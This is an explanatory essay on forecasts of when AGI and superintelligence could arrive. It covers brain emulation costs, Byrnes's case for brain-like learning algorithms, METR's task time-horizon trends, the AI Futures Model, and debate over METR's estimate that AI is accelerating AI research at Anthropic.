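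Schons, who led the 2025 review, gives an earlier date based on current costs and interviews with experts. He expects a good emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons within three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

Schons calls these budgets and timelines optimistic, and says that human emulation could easily take 20 to 50 years longer than his date of the late 2040s, which extends the range to about 2100. The budget also requires prices to fall, because he estimates that the first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would be generic humans without any particular person's memories.

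In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organization, also estimated three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for a human. It was reporting on the same review, and one of the review's authors works there, so this is not an independent forecast.

On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024), by will_aldred, stood at 1% in late 2025, with 76 forecasters. A question on whether uploading will come before AGI also stood at 1%. Yet the site's forecasters gave a 65% chance that treatments for radical life extension would be widely available five years after AGI. They apparently expect AGI to speed up biology a great deal, but not to lead to mind uploading.

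### Could superintelligent AI finish the job in a year?

Some people think superintelligent AI could produce an emulation within about a year, even if human researchers would need decades. It could presumably automate neuron tracing and design better experiments, microscopes and models. Several steps would still take time because they depend on how fast cells grow and chemicals spread through tissue. The durations below are rough minimums for a project with almost unlimited money.

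| Step | What limits its speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the rules | Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature, and a second batch must confirm the results | 3 to 6 months |
| Test everything on a mouse | Preparing and scanning the brain, then comparing the emulation with the animal's earlier behavior | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a person | The same steps for 2,400 times the volume | 2 to 4 months |

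Together these come to between 7 and 14 months. The steps have to happen mostly in this order because the builders won't know which molecules to label until they know the rules. The scan destroys the brain, so they can't go back for a molecule they left out. With a mouse, they could repeat the test on another animal in a few months, but with a person the mistake would be irreversible.

The human scan would also need a new industry to build its microscopes. Imaging the brain in three months would take about 64,000 microscopes that combine LICONN's detail with ExA-SPIM's speed, and nobody has built such a microscope. At ExA-SPIM's price, they would cost $11 billion to $16 billion. If the project used electron microscopes instead, it would need about 770,000. If the labels required five rounds of imaging, these numbers would be five times as large. Factories could build the microscopes while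 other teams worked on the rules, but only if the design did not depend on their findings.

AI might make some of this work unnecessary. Detailed simulations of molecules could replace many experiments on lab-grown neurons, though researchers would still need real neurons to check the simulations. A way to scan living brains would avoid the slicing, but it would have to read synapses throughout 1.2 liters of tissue that scatters light. If each synapse takes about 100 bits to describe, describing all of them would take about 2 petabytes.

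Checking a software copy of a brain could take longer than making it. A copy that behaves normally for an hour may still have slightly wrong rules for learning, and the resulting errors would build up over months. If the copy runs at human speed, testers would have to run it for a full year to find out whether it stays sane that long.

The project would therefore take at least about a year, even if every step worked at the first attempt. Two to five years seems more realistic for a superintelligence that controls a large industrial base and wants an emulation. On physical grounds alone, Metaculus's 1% looks too low. That estimate makes more sense if AGI takes years to become superintelligence, or if few people want to spend billions of dollars on emulations once cheaper AI can do the same work. People might then build emulations mainly because they trust a copied human more than an AI.

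Emulation could come before AGI only if current AI methods stalled for decades while neuroscience kept advancing. But a stall in AI would also slow neuroscience, because tracing neurons depends on AI. Researchers would also probably reach another kind of AGI first. To emulate a person who can learn, they must discover the rules by which neurons change with experience, and they could then use those rules to try to build a brain-like AGI without scanning anyone.

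## When could an AI that learns as the brain does be built?

Steven Byrnes thinks that the brain's learning rules are simple enough for a small team to program, and that training a brain-like AGI would then be cheap. His forecast of when one could be built therefore depends on when somebody discovers those rules.

### One learning method, repeated across the cortex

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. If Byrnes is right, the regions that handle vision, language and movement run much the same algorithm and differ mainly in what they have learned.

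Byrnes's second argument doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform. The instructions for building a whole brain have to fit in the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has found yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models, whereas a complete and correct theory could be run as a program that could do whatever people do.

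Byrnes believes that language models lack this core and will never reach superintelligence, whatever further training or tools they get. They owe most of their ability to imitating human text, which makes them capable quickly but gives them no clear way to go beyond what people already know. Children who grow up without a grammatical language, by contrast, create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Byrnes expects that a language model trained from scratch on text without grammar would never develop grammar.

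He also doubts that a model could learn by imitation how to keep learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he writes that if developers found a way for language models to learn continually, the learning would come from the program that collects new data and updates the weights.

Byrnes's forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* assumes the claim about language models without defending it. He repeated the claim in the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026), writing that language models can't do a certain kind of "figuring things out", "not now and not ever". He finds it tricky to turn this into predictions about what future models will fail at, which makes the claim hard to test.

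### From GPT-4 to ten chips

Byrnes guesses that brain-like AGI would need a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4:

2 × 10^25 FLOP ÷ 1,000 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

This is a fiftieth of the 10^24 FLOP that Cotra's central estimate gives for a human lifetime. Most of the gap disappears with Byrnes's lower figure for the brain, 10^14 FLOP/s, and an upbringing of 20 years instead of 32:

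10^14 FLOP/s × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds = 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

The rest of the reduction comes from programming the learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. Byrnes thinks this would reduce the compute by a factor of about 100, but a factor of three is enough to reach 2 × 10^22 FLOP. With the full factor of 100, training would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of GPT-4's total.

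Ten H100s could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 23 days for about $14,000, at the speed and price that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. Byrnes similarly expects a couple of weeks on roughly ten such chips. He also says that a single gaming card might manage it in "many months". An RTX 4090 would take more than seven years to do 2 × 10^22 FLOP, even at its full advertised speed, so he must have a much smaller total in mind for that claim.

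These figures depend on an unusually low ratio of computation for learning to computation for working. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that a brain uses about 20 times as much computation in growing from a newborn's to a 20-year-old engineer's as it then uses in a year of work. Karnofsky had estimated the same ratio for AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference except that the algorithms are different.

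The first brain-like AGI could need far more compute than later ones. Byrnes writes that if his hardware estimate is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss an important principle and make up for it with brute force. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects something like this. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he thinks early versions might need about 1,000 times the compute a human brain uses in a lifetime. On Cotra's figure for the brain, that would be 10^27 FLOP, too much for a small team but within reach of the largest AI companies.

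### Waiting for an idea

In 2020, companies could already afford as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, so cheap training does not by itself bring the date forward. Even if the brain performs 1,000 times as many operations as Byrnes thinks, the lifetime total is less than 10^26 FLOP, which companies can afford now.

Low training costs could still shorten the search a little. At $14,000 a run, a group with $1.4 million could train a hundred candidate designs at full scale. But the group would first need designs worth training, and Byrnes thinks progress depends on researchers trying out ideas on toy models.

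In June 2025 he estimated that such an AI was "probably 5 to 25 years" away, which means 2030 to 2050, but said that nobody really knows. He added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 but left the range unchanged.

He answers people who find this range too early by saying that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. Companies had to build huge data centers and train many experts during that time, and a new kind of AI could use both from the start. Deep learning itself was a minor field as recently as 2012. For those who find the range too late, his reply is that hard ideas can easily take until 2050 to work out. He doubts that anyone will succeed within five years, based on his own impression of where the research stands. He did not calculate either end of the range, so it deserves less weight than his detailed work on hardware might suggest.

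A simple idea can go unnoticed for a long time. Byrnes gives the examples of wheels on suitcases and the theory of causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. He is answering the common objection that if a far better kind of AI were possible, someone would have found it by now, given how much money it would make. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare. His examples don't help much in estimating when this kind of AI could be built, because we can only list the ideas that somebody eventually had.

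### How much less data do people need?

The most familiar evidence that AI lacks something the brain has is the amount of data it needs. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post that tries to explain the difference away, gives the usual comparisons:

| Skill | A person's experience | A machine's experience |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A few dozen hours of practice | Billions of miles of data |
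| StarCraft II, at a high level | Well under a year of play | 18 years of human games, then 13,300 years of play against itself |
| Language | About 100 million words by age 12 | 15 to 40 trillion tokens |

The StarCraft figure is for AlphaStar and is much lower than the 400,000 years Cotra reported. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three quarters of a word in English, so a language model is trained on at least 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

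According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, these comparisons are unfair because a teenager who starts to drive has spent 16 or more years learning how the world works. Dubey and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters in a simple video game by disguising the objects so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a monster by its looks. Players finished the original game in under two minutes but needed more than 20 for the disguised version, which they explored almost at random.

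Children also learn from much more than words. The post estimates how much information reaches a child's brain from the eyes by age 12:

10^6 nerve fibers × 10 bits per second × 1.2 × 2 × 10^8 waking seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

The factor of 1.2 accounts for a second eye that sees nearly the same scene. At 4 bits per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so by this measure the child receives 15 times as much data as the language model.

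Byrnes objected in the comments that people who are born blind, or are both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as everyone else, although he believes that more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. This is a strong objection because it shows that human intelligence doesn't depend on the huge stream of images. But it doesn't restore the original gap, because by his own figure a blind child would still receive roughly 2.4 × 10^13 bits by age 12, about a seventh as much as the text corpus. How much of that is useful for learning is unknown, so the true gap could be almost anywhere between sevenfold and 100,000-fold.

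A second explanation is that AI systems can learn from less data if they build a model of their environment and try out actions in it. EfficientZero V2, a program of this kind, played each of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours and beat the human score in 15 of them. It did far worse than people at games that require long exploration for rare rewards, scoring 100 in *Private Eye* compared with about 70,000 for people.

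Byrnes thinks imagined practice should be counted. If AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had needed only 100 real games and imagined the other 40 million, he would still want to know about the 40 million. He also argues that people can't secretly practice on that scale, because someone replaying a chess game in their head isn't taking in much else.

The third explanation is size. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, nearly 5,000 times the roughly 32 billion parameters that can fit on a Tesla's computer. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that a network this small needs data from billions of miles of driving to make up for its size.

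Byrnes grants that this story "hangs together" but does not believe it. He points out that a brain keeps learning all its life and that its circuits look nothing like the layers of a language model. He also proposes a fairer test, in which any existing general-purpose learning program would get 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. He is sure it would not learn to drive, because otherwise someone would have done this instead of the much harder work that went into self-driving cars.

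The post agrees that a few ideas are missing but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving. That is hundreds of times as much driving practice as a teenager gets, but far less than a teenager's total experience. Nobody has run either test.

The two sides disagree about when such an AI could be built and how much computation it would need. If the missing pieces are extensions of known methods, researchers could add them over the next few years without a major breakthrough. But the post argues that most of these pieces will probably save data by using more computation, and that an AGI is unlikely to be trainable with less than 1,000 times the computation of a gaming card. Byrnes replies that he bases his low estimate mainly on how much computation the brain does, not on how little data people need,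 so his estimate of the training compute could be right even if he is wrong about data.

### What made language models more efficient?

Language models have become much cheaper to train to a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that better methods have helped as much as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that little of this gain came from better learning algorithms.

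He relies mostly on Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to see how much each one contributed. Together, the innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

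Most of the difference comes from scale, because the transformer's efficiency advantage over older designs grows with the size of the model. If that advantage were ten times as large at the scale of 2025 as at the scale of 2018, Epoch AI's method would record a tenfold improvement between those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer, better learning algorithms have made training about ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of roughly 30% a year.

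He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, some 600 times less. Byrnes suggests one way to divide up the saving:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600.

These factors are guesses that he chose to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. He also says he has no experience of training language models. But Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, independently argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress actually comes from better data, though he relies more on experience than on measurements.

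Byrnes cares where AI's yearly gains come from mainly because the answer affects how quickly a new kind of AI would improve once it worked. It also affects estimates of when that AI could be built. If most of the gains come from data and scale, they are poor evidence that researchers are getting closer to the brain's way of learning. He finds the transformer a more encouraging precedent because that single design made more difference than all the later refinements together.

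### Is the brain's method really simple?

The genome limits the complexity of the brain's learning algorithm less than it may seem to. At 50 bytes a line, the genome's 750 million bytes would make a program of 15 million lines. If only 1% of the genome describes how the brain learns, that is still 150,000 lines. A small team could write that much, but finding the right lines by trial and error would be harder. So the algorithm may not be simple, even though the genome argument shows that nobody has to specify every synapse.

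Greenblatt adds that a simple core can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet researchers needed many years to get them to work this well. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some settings, such as how brain regions connect and how fast they learn, but thinks a few programmers could work them out by experiment. He believes that much of the brain's other complexity only compensates for the limits of living tissue. For example, he thinks the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, exists only to make up for how slowly nerves carry signals, so a chip would not need it. Any one detail could plausibly be unnecessary, but nobody can know which are safe to ignore until a simplified version works.

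Other researchers, including Millidge, think machine learning has already found much of what makes the cortex work. Supporters point out that several quite different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer and none clearly beats it, which suggests that the rest is mostly a matter of scale. But these designs have a lot in common, including how developers train them, so they may share a limit that the brain does not have. Byrnes's main answer is that no existing program can do what the cortex does. That shows AI lacks something the brain has, but the brain may do that part outside the cortex.

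The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested one such part in a podcast interview reported in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. He proposed that people may learn from so little data because the genome gives them a rich set of built-in rewards, such as curiosity, pain and social approval, which would direct a child's attention to the experiences that teach the most. AI research offers some support for this idea. Agent57, a program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in all 57 games of an Atari test, including some in which earlier programs had failed because rewards were so rare.

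If Marblestone is right, neuroscience could supply the missing ideas, and developers could add them to present methods. Developers might copy curiosity fairly easily, but social drives, which evolution shaped over millions of years, may be much harder to reproduce. Byrnes studies these drives because he thinks they matter for making AI safe, but in the same post he doubts that they explain much of the difference in ability.

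### Could AI find the algorithm first?

All these estimates assume that people will do most of the searching for the brain's learning method. AI systems might instead discover it, even if they can never learn that way themselves. Byrnes expects language models to be useful research tools, like a search engine or a programming library, but not to make the discovery on their own. He also says he is not sure he cares who makes it, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterward.

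The second answer is reasonable for someone who studies safety, but a forecaster has to consider how AI researchers could change the date. If AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, brain-like AGI could follow soon after, well before the middle of Byrnes's range. Because training would take little compute, thousands of AI researchers could test their ideas without waiting for new data centers.

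His first answer has become harder to defend now that AI systems have settled open problems in mathematics, such as the unit distance conjecture in geometry. In the comments on *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes replies that mathematicians can quickly understand such results using concepts they already have, so the AI has not built a large new body of knowledge. The post itself argues that language models are at their best when they can draw on human examples and check their results automatically. The search for a learning algorithm partly fits that description, since a computer can measure how quickly each candidate learns. But a promising candidate may look unimpressive for a long time before it does anything existing AI can't, so an automatic test could reject the right idea.

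How long the search takes also depends on how different the new method has to be. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the main steps toward today's AI as modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and models that reason at length in 2024. The gaps between them are seven, five and two years. If brain-like learning is one more step of this size, it could arrive around the start of Byrnes's range even without AIs doing the research. Byrnes expects a much larger break, closer to starting again from the neural networks of the 1950s. The list doesn't help estimate how long that would take.

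## When does superintelligence arrive if present methods continue to improve?

Forecasters who expect present methods to keep improving can make their calculations without reference to the brain. They measure what AI systems do now, extend the trend and work out when it will reach a milestone. This was hardly possible in 2020, when the best systems could do almost none of the work that Cotra wanted to forecast. By 2025, forecasters had a trend to extend, because AI agents (language models that can run programs and act over many steps) were finishing software tasks that take skilled people more than an hour.

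Extending the curve assumes that developers can keep improving the same kind of system at roughly the recent pace. If language models have a ceiling, as some researchers argue, the curve will flatten. Extending it also assumes that progress on the measured tasks, mostly software problems with checkable answers, will lead to general ability. Forecasters usually argue that an AI good enough at programming and AI research could help build successors that do everything else.

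### Timing tasks with people

METR's method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper uses 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data between formats takes about an hour, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes a full working day. Skilled professionals first attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours in all. For those tasks, the length is the average time of the successful attempts.

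AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, that probability is 50%, so the horizon is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Across the leading models of those years, it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

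Horizons for 80% success are four to six times shorter than those for 50% success. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours should therefore succeed at about 80% of eight-hour tasks and, because the success curve is symmetrical on a log scale of task length, at about 20% of 200-hour tasks.

A horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task. On some real repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and that AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A 40-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only two to eight hours of work by someone who knows the project.

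Progress sped up after 2024. *METR Time Horizons* put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly a tenfold increase a year, and considered a return to seven months by the end of 2026, which did not happen. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks because the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the new results put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a work week.

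A working month is 167 hours. A 40-hour horizon has to double log2(167 ÷ 40) = 2.06 times to reach it:

- If it doubles every 3.6 months, this takes 7.4 months, until about July 2027.
- If it doubles every seven months, this takes 14.4 months, until early 2028.

In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues had projected that the same milestone would arrive between mid-2028 and mid-2031. An employer might want 80% success, which means starting from about eight hours instead of 40. The dates then become March 2028 and June 2029.

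These dates depend more on the doubling time than on today's exact horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift the date by about four months.

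The tasks are also a narrow sample, which matters more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other skills, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed in length, and METR expects them to span several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If AI's horizon for some skill is a hundredth of its horizon for software, and both grow tenfold a year, the horizon for that skill will reach any given length two years after the software horizon does.

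Models may be further behind in judgment. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning when a computer can check its answers, as in programming and mathematics, but this is harder when it takes months to find out whether a research direction was good. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment from the November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

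### How long a task is long enough?

Even a forecaster who trusts the trend must decide how long a horizon AI needs before it can replace an AI company's human programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the *Q2.5* and *Q3.5* updates, at first required 80% success on tasks that take a person three years. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he lowered this to one year in the spring because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third shortens the forecast by 1.6 doublings, or about half a year at the four months per doubling he then assumed.

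A working year is about 2,000 hours. Starting from eight hours, the 80% horizon would reach that length after eight doublings, in spring 2029 at the recent pace or mid-2031 at the older one.

But the pace may not stay constant. Someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings may come faster than earlier ones. If longer projects eventually require no new skills, the horizon becomes infinite while the AI is still improving at an ordinary rate. However, a constant doubling time fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a score, and AI does worse on messier ones. A model might manage year-long tasks like METR's and still be unable to replace a team that has to work out what its users want. Lifland and colleagues write that people disagree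 strongly about how much the trend will speed up, and that different assumptions about this can lead to vastly different dates.

### The AI Futures Model

The group's model, first published in December 2025, tracks effective compute and three milestones:

- With an *Automated Coder*, the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- With a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
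- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The modelers use the term "research taste" for the judgment that separates a coder from a researcher. A company with an Automated Coder can set up experiments quickly, but it will waste computing power if it chooses bad ones. In the model, faster coding and better judgment both speed up the search for better algorithms. Those algorithms increase effective compute, which further improves the AI, as in Davidson's 2023 model. In August 2026 the modelers added the time it takes to train a new AI with the improved methods, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

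By then they no longer relied on time horizons alone to date the Automated Coder. They preferred coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. In Kokotajlo's median estimate, uplift is 2, the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. A simple extrapolation then gives

log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months = 21 months,

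or May 2028. The full model, which combines this method with time horizons and company revenue, gave him an earlier date.

This method has a clearer endpoint than time horizons, but its starting point is uncertain. One METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in April 2026. Starting the same calculation at 1.04 gives spring 2030, and starting it at 4 gives fall 2027.

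In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The model's first forecasts, in December, gave later dates, but the forecasts have since moved earlier. The table gives the median date for an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

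In eight months, Kokotajlo's expected wait fell from about four years to 15 months. The April change came mainly from new models that followed the faster time-horizon trend. The group also judged in April that events were moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August it raised that estimate to 70–90%.

The medians don't show how uncertain each forecaster was. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder before June 2027 and a 10% chance of none before October 2070. For Kokotajlo, the later date was April 2030. They used the same model and saw the same data, so most of the difference came from the inputs each chose.

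### METR's study of Anthropic

In August, even Kokotajlo gave only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and METR accepted no payment.

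METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgment is that progress on well-specified tasks is now about twice as fast, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

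Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. A new training method can also produce a speed-up of this size. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as other models. A new method like this would speed up progress even if human researchers had done all the work.

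Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this material could help other developers move faster. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the figure is right.

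METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though employees saw early signs that it might soon. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, could fully automate AI research.

### From a doubled pace to a superhuman researcher in 2027

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone multiplies the pace by 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. They had considered such a large speedup from AI very unlikely this early. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of it happening by November 2026 was less than 4%.

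They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained with each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
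| Keep only the runs of the full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only those of the model's many simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. Only this method includes the further acceleration from AI's own research, which is one reason its date is the earliest. It is also the only one that can reasonably forecast abilities beyond AI research, so the 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 depends heavily on it. A Superhuman AI Researcher that arrives in February rather than December has ten more months to improve its successors before the year ends.

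The filtered model deserves less trust than its precise date suggests. Its designers kept a small set of runs they had thought improbable and assumed the model describes those futures correctly. But they could not establish why the original forecast had failed, and if the model's structure is at fault, filtering its runs will not fix it. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI was useful, though designing evaluations is only one kind of research.

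The four simpler methods mostly agree on 2027, but they are not independent. Nearly all of them draw on data from one company over about a year, and several use its employees' opinions.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how much AI must be helping individual researchers if METR is right. She has colleagues at METR but did not work on the study or see its redacted evidence.

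If larger training runs and better algorithms each supply half of the normal growth in effective compute, and training compute stays on trend, algorithms must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labor and computation for experiments. If these matter equally and the computation also stays on trend, progress rises with the square root of labor, so labor must become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates that after several months labor would have to be about ten times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put the figure at twelve.

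Tadepalli finds such numbers implausible. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

If AI made labor seven times as productive, which he had earlier calculated would be enough to explain most of the acceleration, Anthropic could lose 91% of its experimental compute and still progress as fast as it would without AI, since 7^0.55 × 0.09^0.45 is about 1. He doubts that its researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same formula, this implies that the newest models make labor about 1.3 times as productive, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

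The OpenAI question compares new AI with older AI, so the full benefit over working without AI must be larger. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) also compared two models and found a bigger gain. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 to speed up a training program needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. Both results are far below twelve, and the average gain across research is probably smaller than METR's because its task has a clear score and suits AI well.

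Tadepalli's other explanation is extra computing power for experiments. He points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute but not in experimental compute. If experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model gives 1.24 times the usual progress with no additional help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive also has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli's later *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half, which would mean AI is multiplying the pace by less than 1.45 instead of 1.7. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

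A defender of METR's estimate could reply that AI deserves some credit for the extra experiments too, if Anthropic paid for them because AI had made its researchers faster. METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR took this into account. The distinction affects the date because, if each round of improvement needs many more chips, progress can accelerate only as fast as the company can obtain them.

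Tadepalli also notes that Google DeepMind's public models have caught up with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its results on automating research look weaker than Anthropic's. If AI assistance already determined who was ahead, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be larger.

His objection that the step beyond AI research may depend on data from other fields applies even if METR's estimate is exactly right. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the opposite view, that a Superhuman AI Researcher would quickly build an AI able to do the rest. A very good researcher might find ways for AI to learn from much less data. Nobody has evidence from such a system, so the 35–65% forecast depends at this point on the model's assumptions.

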